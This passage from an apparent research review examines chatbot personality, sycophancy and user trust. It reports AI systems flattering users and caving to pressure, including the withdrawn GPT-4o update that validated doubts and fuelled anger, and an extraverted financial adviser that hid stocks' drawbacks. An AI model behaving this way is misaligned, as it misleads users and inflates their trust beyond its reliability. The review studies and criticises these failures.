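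These correlations were strong, but the differences in behaviour were small. Llama's average agreement score was .09 for the more agreeable half of the characters and .01 for the less agreeable half. No model showing the effect had a gap of more than about eight points on a 100-point scale.

The same nine models were also less sycophantic, on average, when they played a character than when they answered as a general assistant. Llama's sycophancy score was .36 as an assistant and .05 across all the characters. In all nine models, even the more agreeable half of the characters agreed less than the default assistant. Shah and colleagues suggest that a character gives the model something to stay consistent with when a user presses it. If so, a designer worried about sycophancy should compare an agreeable persona with the default as well as with a disagreeable persona.

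The pattern did not hold for every model. The smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed with everything. In the largest, GPT-OSS 20B, more agreeable characters agreed slightly less, with a correlation of −.48 and a gap of 1.5 points. One reversed result cannot show that larger models resist the effect, especially because the effect had no clear relationship with size across the thirteen models.

It is also unclear whether the test measured sycophancy. The opinions had no correct answers, and a character may agree with one because it fits that character. A therapist and an asset-stripper would probably disagree about welfare even if neither cared about pleasing the user. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) addresses this problem by pressing a model toward a claim and then against it, and measuring how far its agreement moves. If the agreement doesn't come from sycophancy, the model should give much the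 same answer both times.

The result also differs from that of Han and colleagues, whose prompts for agreeableness hardly changed sycophancy. A full character description may affect behaviour more than trait adjectives do, or Shah and colleagues may have measured differences in the characters' opinions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a public product involved ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were then using each week. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most of them were using, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains that the company had wanted to improve the model's default personality and had relied too much on short-term feedback. It describes the resulting replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

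OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. According to this account, the release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

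OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by scoring its replies and making the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

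This fits the explanation that raters, in this case ordinary users, reward agreement. It is not a clean test, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memories of past conversations. OpenAI also called its diagnosis preliminary and published no warmth score or comparison group, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from making the personality friendlier.

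According to OpenAI's account, the company had no specific test for sycophancy before it released the model. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it early liked it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the strength of the other results. Asking users whether they like an agent is a poor way to find sycophancy, since flattery may be one of the things they like. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when users respond well.

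### Accurate but cold

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent to put accuracy first. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction in *FIGS* on eight widely used models, including GPT-6-Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1. These are much newer than the models in the warmth studies.

Another language model played the user and exchanged five messages with the tested model in each of 500 scenarios. The simulated user repeated requests, cited personal experience and pushed back, as real people do. An AI judge then scored sycophancy separately from failures to give needed support. For example, a team leader might be frustrated with a colleague who missed a deadline and claim, without evidence, that the colleague did it deliberately. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and points out that the delay does not prove intent.

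With a baseline prompt, the eight models were sycophantic in 26 to 64 percent of the scenarios that tested for sycophancy, but seven of them failed to give support in no more than 5.5 percent of the support scenarios. Nearly all the sycophancy came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of it. The most common failure was giving up a sound position because the user insisted, even though the user offered no new evidence.

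A prompt that put accuracy first cut sycophancy sharply in every model. The rate fell from 64.4 to 7.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4 to 3.1 percent for GPT-6-Astra. But failures of support rose in all eight models, significantly in five. They rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent for Gemini and from 0.9 to 15.5 percent for GPT-6-Astra. In most of these failures, the model ignored or misdescribed what users had said about their feelings. About half of the failures were severe, while nearly all the remaining sycophancy was mild.

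Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a balanced prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth. It kept the rules about holding a position under pressure, allowed warmth in proportion to the situation, and told the model to recognise what the user had disclosed. In the four models tested, sycophancy fell by about half or more from the baseline, to 24.9 percent for Gemini and 8.2 percent for GPT-6-Astra. The models failed to give support in at most 2 of 110 scenarios. The accuracy prompt still reduced sycophancy more than the balanced prompt did. The researchers had adjusted the balanced prompt by hand until it did well on their scoring rules, so it may do less well in other conversations.

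Warmth can also crowd out useful information even when the agent doesn't falsely agree with the user. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, call this goal displacement. In their example, a user has just lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A reply that shows goal displacement reassures the user and suggests talking to friends, but doesn't mention filing an unemployment claim, which takes weeks to process. To detect this, raters ignore every purely supportive sentence and judge whether the rest is a complete answer.

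The 18 models gave sympathy in place of practical help in 0 to 37.7 percent of scenarios with a practical obstacle, depending on the model. Some models made the opposite mistake, offering unrequested solutions in up to 41.9 percent of scenarios where the person wanted comfort. A designer can apply the same deletion test to an airline agent by removing the sympathy from its reply to Ana. If nothing useful remains, the warm setting has replaced the answer about her tax refund.

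### Training warmth without sycophancy

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, and rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They did not test either idea. For the airline, a training example might be a reply that acknowledges how upsetting a cancelled trip is but still says clearly that the fare is non-refundable.

Rewarding empathy without checking the facts is riskier. Shi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards that centred on empathy. Another model assigned the rewards and also rated accuracy, but it had no correct answers to compare with. Empathy on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, but scores for general knowledge and honesty under pressure each fell by about six points. This was a single training run, so the exact figures may not be typical.

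There is better evidence that preference training can make warmth less likely to displace practical help. Ariel and Laban compared versions of the open model OLMo-2 saved at different stages of training. In scenarios that combined distress with a practical obstacle, displacement was 52.3 percent after the model had learned to imitate example replies and 13.8 percent after preference training. Raters' preferences may still encourage another fault in warm replies.

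Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling a model to avoid sycophancy reduced it moderately and sometimes increased it. Having the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked much better, bringing sycophancy close to zero in all six models they tested. The models still responded to real evidence.

Training a model to resist pressure from users can also make it less willing to correct its own mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to keep a correct answer when a user merely insisted that it was wrong. Afterward, the models were often less willing to correct a wrong answer, even when given a reference note with the evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of giving in to unsupported pressure fell by 33 percentage points, but its rate of correcting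 its own mistakes fell by about 50. Training on both skills together only partly solved the problem.

A company that trains its agent to keep its answers when users disagree should therefore also test it with users who are right. If a traveller insists that a fare is refundable and pastes in the airline's confirmation saying so, the agent should change its answer.

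## Which personalities users prefer, and whether matching them helps

A designer can give every user the same agent or fit the agent's manner to each person. The second approach is worthwhile only if people differ predictably in what they like, and psychologists have two rival hypotheses about how they differ. According to the similarity-attraction hypothesis, people prefer partners like themselves, so a quiet traveller would want a quiet airline agent. According to the complementarity hypothesis, people prefer partners who make up for what they lack, so the same traveller would want a talkative agent.

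*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) cites strong evidence from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, that similarity between two people is linked to attraction. The results for similarity between users and agents are much less consistent.

### Early experiments

Nass and colleagues designed their 1995 experiment with dominant and submissive computers to test the similarity hypothesis. They concluded that people respond to a computer's personality as they would to a similar personality in a human.

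Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee extended this work to synthetic speech in 2001. Extraverts and introverts visited a bookselling website where an extraverted or introverted computer voice read book reviews aloud. People preferred the voice whose personality resembled their own. Rahman and Desai add that the effect was weaker in text. This may be because a voice can convey personality through speed, pitch and loudness as well as wording.

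A year earlier, Katherine Isbister and Nass had unexpectedly found the opposite, that people tended to favour a character whose personality complemented their own. They used an on-screen character that expressed extraversion or introversion through its words and body language, which sometimes conflicted. People recognised the cues and preferred characters whose words and body language agreed. Nass worked on both studies, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from laboratories with rival theories. The agents were different, though, and people may relate differently to a visible character than to a voice that reads reviews.

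### Purchases, disclosure and liking

In *Making conversations with chatbots more personalized*, Shumanov and Johnson (2021) analysed more than 57,000 chatbot interactions. They used machine learning to predict consumers' personalities and varied the chatbot's language to express different personalities. Consumers engaged more and were more likely to buy when the chatbot's personality matched their own, at least in interactions "involving social gain". The sample is by far the largest in this area, and purchases are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers.

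*Birds of a feather flock together* compared two chatbots that recommend products, one more extraverted than the other. It found that both more and less extraverted users were more satisfied with the chatbot like themselves. Satisfied users also thought better of the products.

Companies also want customers to share information, such as an email address or an interest in a product. Gnewuch, Yu and Maedche (2020), in *The Effect of Perceived Similarity in Dominance on Customer Self-Disclosure to Chatbots*, had 205 people use either a dominant chatbot, which used many assertions and commands, or a submissive one. People who felt similar to their chatbot were more likely to accept its advice, which in turn led them to disclose more. However, the researchers could assign only the chatbot's style, not how similar participants felt to it, so some participants may have felt similar to the chatbot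 because they found its advice sensible.

In *Examining User Preference for Agreeableness in Chatbots* (Völkel and Kaya, 2021), 30 people talked to agreeable, neutral and disagreeable versions of a chatbot. Agreeable people particularly liked the agreeable version, but disagreeable people showed no similar preference for the disagreeable one. Most participants liked the disagreeable version less, whatever their own personality.

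Some tests found that matching had little or no effect. According to Rahman and Desai, a 2024 study of an advising chatbot tried matching on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and only extraversion had much effect. Spagnolli and Gamberini (2025), in *Similarity attracts, or does it?*, simulated a text-based health assistant in several styles. Participants rated the assistant's personality, their own personality and how engaged they felt, and similarity made no difference to engagement. Spagnolli and Gamberini also object that an agent has to learn a user's personality before it can imitate it, which is a considerable loss of privacy for a benefit that may not exist.

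The evidence on matching extraversion is also mixed. *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth* reports a preregistered experiment with 401 people in which a voice assistant gave out misinformation about COVID-19. Extraverts appreciated an extraverted assistant, but introverts showed no corresponding preference for an introverted one. According to a summary from NJIT, the New Jersey university whose researchers led the study, people who identified with their assistant enjoyed it more and were also more critical of what it told them.

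Most of the positive results involve extraversion or dominance, which are fairly easy to convey in words. Most of these studies also treated a match as all or nothing on one trait, but a person can be close to an agent on some Big Five traits and far from it on others.

### Three travel planners

Rahman and Desai measured how closely each user and agent matched across all five traits at once. They recruited 150 adults in the United States and had each plan a one-day summer trip to New York with an agent built on GPT-4o. Participants had ten minutes to complete seven steps, from naming their top priority, such as food or budget, to producing a timed schedule. The system prompt set the agent low on all five traits for 50 participants, medium for another 50, and high for the rest. Afterwards, participants rated the agent on six qualities.

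| Rating (scale) | Low | Medium | High | Medium significantly better than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (1–5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 | low and high |
| Likeability (1–5, medians) | 4.00 | 4.80 | 4.30 | low and high |
| Human-likeness (1–5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 | low |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 | low |
| Intention to adopt (1–7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 | low |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 | low |

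The medium agent had the best score on all six ratings. Rahman and Desai describe the pattern as an inverted U, in which ratings rise with the level of personality and then fall. The rise is well supported, since the medium agent did significantly better than the low one on every rating. It did significantly better than the high one only on intelligence and likeability, although the difference in intention to adopt came close to significance. The claim in the paper's abstract that medium significantly outperformed both extremes is therefore too strong for the other four ratings. The low and high agents did not differ significantly on any rating.

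Participants called the low agent "a little flat" and said it didn't have much of a personality. Some enjoyed the high agent, but one found it exhausting and compared it to "a teenage cheerleader".

### Do people like moderation?

Rahman and Desai conclude that a medium level of personality is the best default for agents that help with a task. Völkel and Kaya had similarly called for "moderate instead of extreme chatbot personalities". But an experiment that changes five traits together can't show that users liked the moderation itself.

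An agent that is low on all five traits still has a distinct personality, one that is reserved, disagreeable, careless, anxious and incurious. Hardly anybody wants a careless and anxious travel planner, so its poor ratings are little evidence that users prefer moderation. The cheerleader comment about the high agent is mostly a complaint about extraversion, and users are unlikely to object that an agent is too careful with a timetable. An agent with medium extraversion and high conscientiousness might have been rated higher than all three.

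Rahman and Desai defend the design by arguing that the traits tend to go together in people. Their participants' data only partly support this. A statistical analysis of the 150 personality profiles found one underlying dimension that accounted for 34.3 percent of the variation, but conscientiousness was almost unrelated to it. They acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of any one trait, and that prompts for high agreeableness may also produce praise and sycophancy, which users may have been reacting to.

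A clearer test would change one trait at a time to low or high and keep the other four at medium. With an agent that has all five traits at medium for comparison, that makes eleven agents, which would require 550 people at 50 per agent. The test should also include GPT-4o without personality instructions, a comparison that Dregger and colleagues recommend and this experiment left out.

Rahman and Desai believe companies are making their agents too intense. They report that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of that period scored near the top for agreeableness and openness on personality questionnaires. But models' questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how people perceive them, so an unprompted model might still have come across as medium in intensity.

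### Calculating a match

To measure personality match, Rahman and Desai compared each participant's scores on a short Big Five questionnaire with the agent's settings. Both use a scale from 1 to 5, with the agent's low, medium and high settings counted as 1, 3 and 5. The formula is

match = 1 − √(Σ(Pᵢ − Cᵢ)²) / √80

Here Pᵢ is the person's score on trait i and Cᵢ is the agent's setting. The top of the fraction is the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance between the two profiles across all five traits. The scores on each trait can differ by at most 4, so the largest possible distance is √(5 × 4²), or √80. Dividing by √80 keeps the result between 0, for complete opposites, and 1, for identical profiles.

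Suppose Ana, the traveller with the cancelled trip, scores 4 for openness, 4 for conscientiousness, 2 for extraversion, 4 for agreeableness and 3 for emotional stability. Her gaps from the medium agent are 1, 1, −1, 1 and 0. Their squares add to 4, so the distance is 2 and the match is 1 − 2/8.94, or about 0.78. Her gaps from the high agent are −1, −1, −3, −1 and −2. Their squares add to 16, so the distance is 4 and the match is 0.55. Ben, a livelier traveller, scores 5 on everything except emotional stability, where he scores 4.

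| Traveller | Match with low agent | Match with medium agent | Match with high agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Ben | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.89 |

The formula weights all traits equally and does not account for whether the user scores higher or lower than the agent. A traveller who differed from the medium agent only by being two points less extraverted would get 0.78, the same as Ana, though the two might feel very differently about the agent.

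The match score also favours the medium agent. Nobody can be more than 2 points from the middle of a five-point scale, so a person's distance from the medium agent is never more than √20, and their match with it is never below 0.5. Ben's profile is close to the most extreme possible, and he still scores 0.54. In the experiment, the median match was about 0.72 for the medium agent, 0.54 for the high one and 0.30 for the low one, so most people with a good match had used the medium agent.

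This makes the main result hard to interpret. Match correlated with all six ratings, from .231 for human-likeness to .304 for likeability, but those correlations would appear if people liked the medium agent for any reason. To check, Rahman and Desai controlled for which agent each person had used. Match then explained another 2.5 percent of the variation in trust, a borderline result (p = .049 by one test and .084 by another). It explained another 1.8 percent for intelligence and less for the other ratings they report, and none of these results was significant. They suggest that a larger sample might detect these effects.

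The same problem affects Rahman and Desai's grouping of users by type of mismatch. They found a well-matched group, a group that differed from its agent mainly in extraversion and a group that differed on everything. The well-matched users gave the best ratings, but the groups largely reproduce the three experimental conditions. In the well-matched group, 77 percent had used the medium agent, while 92 percent of the extraversion group had used the high agent and 98 percent of the last group had used the low one. Rahman and Desai also cite a participant who said the agent's personality "meshed with mine" as an example of a close match, but that person's score was 0.648, below the median for the medium agent.

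There is slight evidence of a real effect of matching in the extraversion group. Among its 39 members, those who matched the agent better overall trusted it more (correlation of .41) and thought it more intelligent (correlation of .39). Nearly all of them had used the same agent, so differences between agents explain little of this.

Rahman and Desai also compared the traits one at a time. A gap in extraversion went with lower scores on five of the six ratings, and a gap in emotional stability with lower scores on four. A gap in conscientiousness went with lower scores only on intelligence and likeability, but its correlation with likeability (−.288) was the strongest of all. Openness mattered least. Rahman and Desai advise designers to concentrate on extraversion and emotional stability. However, these correlations do not control for which agent people used. Participants were rather introverted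 on average (2.63), so a large gap in extraversion usually meant that the participant had used the cheerleader agent.

### Shared personality and shared opinions

Eder and colleagues varied the agent's personality and opinion separately. They recruited 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and measured their extraversion and their views on one of five proposals, such as higher taxes for the rich or spending on space exploration. Each person then discussed the proposal for three to five minutes with a GPT-5 model. The system prompt made the model extraverted or introverted and had it argue for or against the proposal. They assigned both at random, regardless of the user's own personality and opinion.

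People clearly preferred an agent that shared their opinion, rating it as more competent, trustworthy, warm and satisfying. Eder and colleagues compared the effects of opinion match and personality match on a common scale. Opinion match had coefficients between 0.16 and 0.22 for competence, trust and satisfaction. The coefficients for personality match were slightly negative, between −0.045 and −0.069.

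The small negative effect came from the introverted agent. Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted agent about equally, but the more introverted people were, the less they liked the introverted one. This only partly fits the complementarity hypothesis, which would also predict that introverts like an extraverted agent more than extraverts do. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts had to do more to keep the conversation going when the agent was also reserved, or that people may have become used to outgoing assistants.

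Their result weakens the case for copying a user's extraversion, at least in a short debate. It also suggests another reason people like personalized agents. An agent that adapts to a user's manner may also adopt the user's opinions, and that agreement may account for most of the added liking. Designers who test a matching agent should therefore check whether it has started to agree with people more often.

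### Letting users set the style

If users can adjust an agent themselves, it doesn't have to infer what they like. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with eight five-position sliders. The sliders used dimensions that other researchers had developed for the language model GPT-3: decency, profoundness, vibrancy, engagement, serviceability, instability, neuroticism and subservience. Participants set all eight before each conversation and could then move one slider after each of six exchanges.

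Each participant did three kinds of task. For each kind, the table lists the dimensions that were high in the most common final setting, from highest to lowest, and the share of participants who ended with that setting.

| Task | Subject of the conversation | High dimensions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | stress before a deadline | serviceability, decency, engagement, vibrancy, profoundness | 46.7% |
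| Emotional | a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich | serviceability, profoundness, engagement, decency | 58.3% |
| Appraisal | how to lead a difficult team | serviceability, decency | 58.3% |

People wanted a helpful agent in every task, but the other traits they preferred depended on the task. Preferences also differed within a task. In the informational conversation, 38.3 percent of participants ended with an agent that was high only on serviceability, much plainer than the most common choice. Neither profile had a majority, so giving everyone the same one would not have matched what most participants chose.

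Participants seldom moved the engagement and decency sliders during a conversation but often changed neuroticism, instability and subservience. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues recommend building in the qualities that nearly everyone wants and leaving the others adjustable. Participants also asked for ready-made personalities as starting points and for a label describing the combined effect of their settings. One participant could not imagine what all the sliders would do together, and a quarter of participants reported that moving a slider had little impact.

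Participants reported general trust in AI of 3.57 on a five-point scale before the study, and trust in this particular chatbot of 3.85 after using it. People may trust a good chatbot they have just used more than they trust AI in the abstract. The study had no group without sliders, so it cannot show that control over personality caused the increase. It also did not compare users' settings with their own personalities, so it does not show whether people build agents like themselves.

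### Agents that adapt as they go

Some designers would like the agent to make such adjustments on its own. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai suggest starting every user with a medium agent and changing it gradually. Users could report, for example, that a reply was too extraverted, and the system could also use signals such as edits and requests for clarification.

*Behavior-Adaptive Conversational Agents* (2026) proposes a "Fluid Personality Framework". Before each reply, the system would consider the task, its urgency and what it knows about the user, then choose a role and decide how strongly to express each personality trait. An agent that helps someone exercise might be a planner while they set goals, a cheerleader when they succeed and a tutor when they need an explanation. For an urgent medical reminder, the system would drop the friendly chat and become more serious.

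Rahman and Desai have not tested the framework on users. The closest evidence they cite is a 2025 study by Desai and colleagues of a voice agent that changed roles. It acted as a genie for commands, the computer from *Star Trek* for information, an admirer for social chat and a search engine when something went wrong. People enjoyed it more than an agent with a single role and were more willing to adopt it, but they trusted the two about equally and rated them as similarly intelligent.

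The argument for adapting an agent to the task is stronger than the argument for adapting it to the user's personality. Participants in Jayasiriwardene and colleagues' study chose different settings for different tasks. The framework would also make an agent less extraverted for introverted users, but in Eder and colleagues' experiment, introverted users were the ones who liked the introverted agent least.

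Frequent changes could also make an agent seem inconsistent. Isbister and Nass found that people preferred characters whose cues agreed, although they tested cues that conflicted at the same moment, not over time. Rahman and Desai propose linking phrases to smooth transitions between roles. They also want users to be able to see and override the adjustments, which would help when the system misjudges someone's personality.

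### A well-liked agent may not be a better one

Nearly all this research measures people's opinions of an agent, and a good opinion is weak evidence that the agent helped them. In Rahman and Desai's experiment, 45 of the 50 people with the high agent finished all seven planning steps, as did 44 with the low agent and 41 with the medium one. People rated the medium agent higher but did not finish more plans with it, though the differences are too small to show that it made them less likely to finish. The researchers did not assess the quality of the schedules.

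Ratings of competence have the same weakness. Eder and colleagues instructed their agents without regard to users' beliefs, yet people judged an agent more competent when it agreed with them. They also rated agreeing agents as more persuasive, although their opinions changed more after talking to one that disagreed. Some of this change may be statistical, because people who give a strong opinion once tend to give a milder one the next time. Even so, users' ratings of persuasiveness were a poor guide to how much their opinions changed.

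Purchases and disclosure are actual behaviour, but they mainly measure the company's success. A customer who buys more from a chatbot with a matching personality may have found the right product or spent too much. To find out whether a style helps travellers, the airline would have to track what happens to them, for example by counting how many people in Ana's position claim their €41 before the deadline.

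## Trust, reliance and attachment

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an act. Ana trusts a chatbot if she expects it to give her the right deadline for her tax refund, and she relies on it if she plans around that date without checking. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, define reliance as following an AI's advice in a decision, and describe trust as one of the things that guide it. People also rely on advice they barely trust, for instance when checking would take all evening. They can also rely on a chatbot they find dull, or enjoy talking to one and still look up every answer.

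Whether reliance helps Ana depends on whether the advice is correct.

| | Ana accepts the advice | Ana rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice: "You can claim €41 until 30 June" | Appropriate reliance: she gets the €41 | Underreliance: she doesn't claim and loses the €41 |
| Wrong advice: "Your whole fare is refundable" | Overreliance: she waits for a refund that never comes | Appropriate rejection: she checks the fare rules |

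Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is. If a travel chatbot is right about deadlines 95 times in 100 but about compensation law only 60 times in 100, a traveller with calibrated trust will check its legal answers more often. Calibrated trust doesn't prevent every mistake, because a traveller who accepts every deadline the chatbot gives will still accept five wrong ones in a hundred.

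Changing an agent's style can change how much users trust it without changing its reliability. This may produce miscalibrated rapport, in which users feel more closeness or trust than the agent's competence or reliability warrants. Ana would make this mistake if she concluded that the chatbot must know the refund rules because it seems kind, but not if she just enjoyed a joke with it.

### A financial adviser people wanted to use again

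*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an adviser's personality affects both trust and decisions. The researchers recruited 32 people through a university and analysed results from 31. Each participant used two advisers built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B and played an imaginary investor with each, such as someone who wants steady dividends. The adviser asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four stocks, which the participant ranked. A financial expert had already scored how well each stock suited the investor, so the researchers could correlate the participant's ranking with the expert's.

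The "extroverted" adviser was high in extraversion, agreeableness and openness, and low in conscientiousness and neuroticism. The "conscientious" adviser had the opposite setting on all five traits.

| Measure | Extraverted adviser | Conscientious adviser | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the expert's ranking | .12 | .26 | not reported |
| Intention to use (1–7) | 5.46 | 4.89 | .005 |
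| Emotional trust (1–7) | 5.15 | 5.04 | .600 |
| Trust in competence (1–7) | 6.08 | 5.96 | .538 |
| Overall satisfaction (1–7) | 5.58 | 5.27 | .179 |

People were clearly more willing to use the extraverted adviser. The evidence that it gave worse guidance is weaker, because it is a difference of .14 between two low correlations, with no significance test. Swapping two adjacent stocks in a ranking of four is enough to lower a perfect correlation to .80.

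The paper's abstract also reports greater satisfaction and emotional trust with the extraverted adviser. But the difference in satisfaction was not significant, and emotional trust was higher only among participants whose preferences both advisers had recorded reasonably well (5.24 against 4.71, p = .034). This was one of fourteen comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The extraverted adviser's guidance may have been worse because it was one-sided. It used more positive words, and the researchers who read the conversations found that it emphasized a stock's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks, while the conscientious adviser was more balanced. The personality prompt had therefore changed the content of the advice, as prompts for warmth sometimes do.

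A companion experiment with 29 other people gives better evidence of miscalibrated trust. One adviser knew the investor's preferences and the other did not. When the informed adviser had recorded most of the preferences correctly, participants' rankings correlated with the expert's at .48, significantly higher than the .11 for the uninformed adviser. Yet the participants, who were not finance experts, rated their trust in the two advisers' competence almost equally, at 5.86 and 5.81.

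### Which traits make an answer believable

Credibility is how believable people find a piece of information, whereas trust concerns its source and usually builds over time. Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, measured the credibility of a chatbot's search answers. They had GPT-4 answer questions about landmarks in Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film, then rewrite each answer as a person high or low in one Big Five trait, with instructions to keep the facts. Each of 190 participants read three screenshots, one showing a high level of a trait, one showing a low level of the same trait and one produced with no personality instruction, and rated each answer's credibility from 1 to 7.

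| Trait | Credibility when high | Credibility when low | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 | .87 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 | .63 |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 | .40 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 | .41 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 | .15 (not significant) |

Conscientiousness had by far the largest effect, but readers who found the highly conscientious chatbot's recipes more credible were responding at least partly to better information. Its answers averaged 208 words and gave exact quantities and cooking times. The other chatbot's answers averaged 141 words and included instructions such as "Garlic, chop up a few cloves".

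The neurotic chatbot expressed worry about each ingredient and added questions such as "right?". Byeon and colleagues advise designers to avoid wording that suggests uncertainty. This is sensible if the chatbot has no reason to be uncertain, but if it does, a hedge helps the user decide whether to check, and removing it would make trust less calibrated. The researchers acknowledge that companies could use their findings to make poor information seem more credible.

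Extraversion lowered credibility in Byeon and colleagues' search experiment, whereas Takayanagi and colleagues found that people wanted to use an extraverted adviser. The two results are compatible, since that adviser was also agreeable and emotionally stable, and both qualities raised credibility in the search experiment. People can also enjoy a lively adviser without believing it more, and participants trusted the competence of the two financial advisers about equally. The effect of extraversion on credibility was also fairly weak, and was only borderline significant (p = .06) when Byeon and colleagues analysed all the traits that readers perceived in one statistical model.

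### Warmth and wrong answers

People risk nothing by believing a screenshot, so their credibility ratings do not show whether they would act on an answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a quiz of six multiple-choice questions, with a small payment for each question. The chatbot gave the right answer to three questions and a plausible wrong answer to the other three. For example, one question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress in Nepal and India, and the plausible wrong answer was a mosquito. Participants could search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

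Participants used either a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm one gave the same answers, rewritten with emotional words and emoji. It opened with "Amazing question!" and closed by offering to explore the topic further.

When the chatbot was wrong, people who used the warm version had roughly double the odds of choosing its answer compared with those who used the neutral version (estimated effect 0.72 in log-odds, p = .030). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. Warmth did not detectably change how often people checked or how many questions they answered correctly. People could accept more of the chatbot's wrong answers without getting fewer questions right, because each question had four options and some people may only have exchanged one wrong answer for another.

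Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth increased agreement when the chatbot was wrong. However, the estimate for correct answers was almost as large, at 0.66 (p = .057). Only the effect for wrong answers was statistically significant, but the two estimates are too similar to show that warmth acts specifically on errors. Warmth may make people a little more willing to accept whatever the chatbot tells them.

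A warmer style that makes users accept more of an agent's answers can help or harm them, depending on how accurate the agent is. Suppose an agent answers 80 questions in 100 correctly, and a warmer style raises acceptance of all its answers from 70 to 85 percent. Users then accept 68 correct answers instead of 56, but also 17 wrong ones instead of 14. This is probably a net benefit for restaurant tips, but for drug doses, the harm from three more wrong answers could outweigh the benefit of twelve more correct ones. The calculation assumes that the warmer agent is equally accurate, which is doubtful if its developers made it warm by fine-tuning.

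Being able to check the chatbot's answers did not protect everyone. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. They did better than others when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if their trust did not depend on the quality of the answer. One wrote that they used ChatGPT throughout the day and "kind of blindly trust it". People who thought a question was too hard for a chatbot relied on it too little, tending to reject its correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

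Most people who opened the survey left when they learned about the browser extension. Those who stayed may be less cautious or less worried about privacy than average.

### A warm assistant that argues with experts

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and colleagues report a larger experiment in which warmth had a different effect. They had 407 people in the United Kingdom read about an invented city that planned a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and repeated the decision and the rating.

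The assistant used the same prewritten counterarguments with everyone. With some participants it was warm, using praise and emoji. With others it was tailored, explaining the arguments with analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies. The rest got both styles or neither. Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion by how far confidence in the experts fell, and reliance by whether people changed their decision.

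The neutral, untailored assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone reduced its effect by about seven points, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the neutral one. The differences in reliance were too small to detect. Among people who had first approved the budget, 54 to 60 percent rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5 percent of those who had first rejected it then approved it.

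These decisions count as reliance but not overreliance, because the story was invented and neither side was correct. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered the budget without an assistant. Some people might have changed their minds anyway, or because being asked again suggested that they should.

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference from the quiz. Warmth may matter mainly when people are uncertain, and a mistake about an imaginary city may not have worried anyone. In the quiz, people who found conflicting sources had to choose one, and a friendly tone could sway their choice. Someone judging a flood budget may also prefer a cold but competent source, and see praise and emoji as signs of a sales pitch. A shift of a few points in confidence may also be too small to change a yes-or-no decision.

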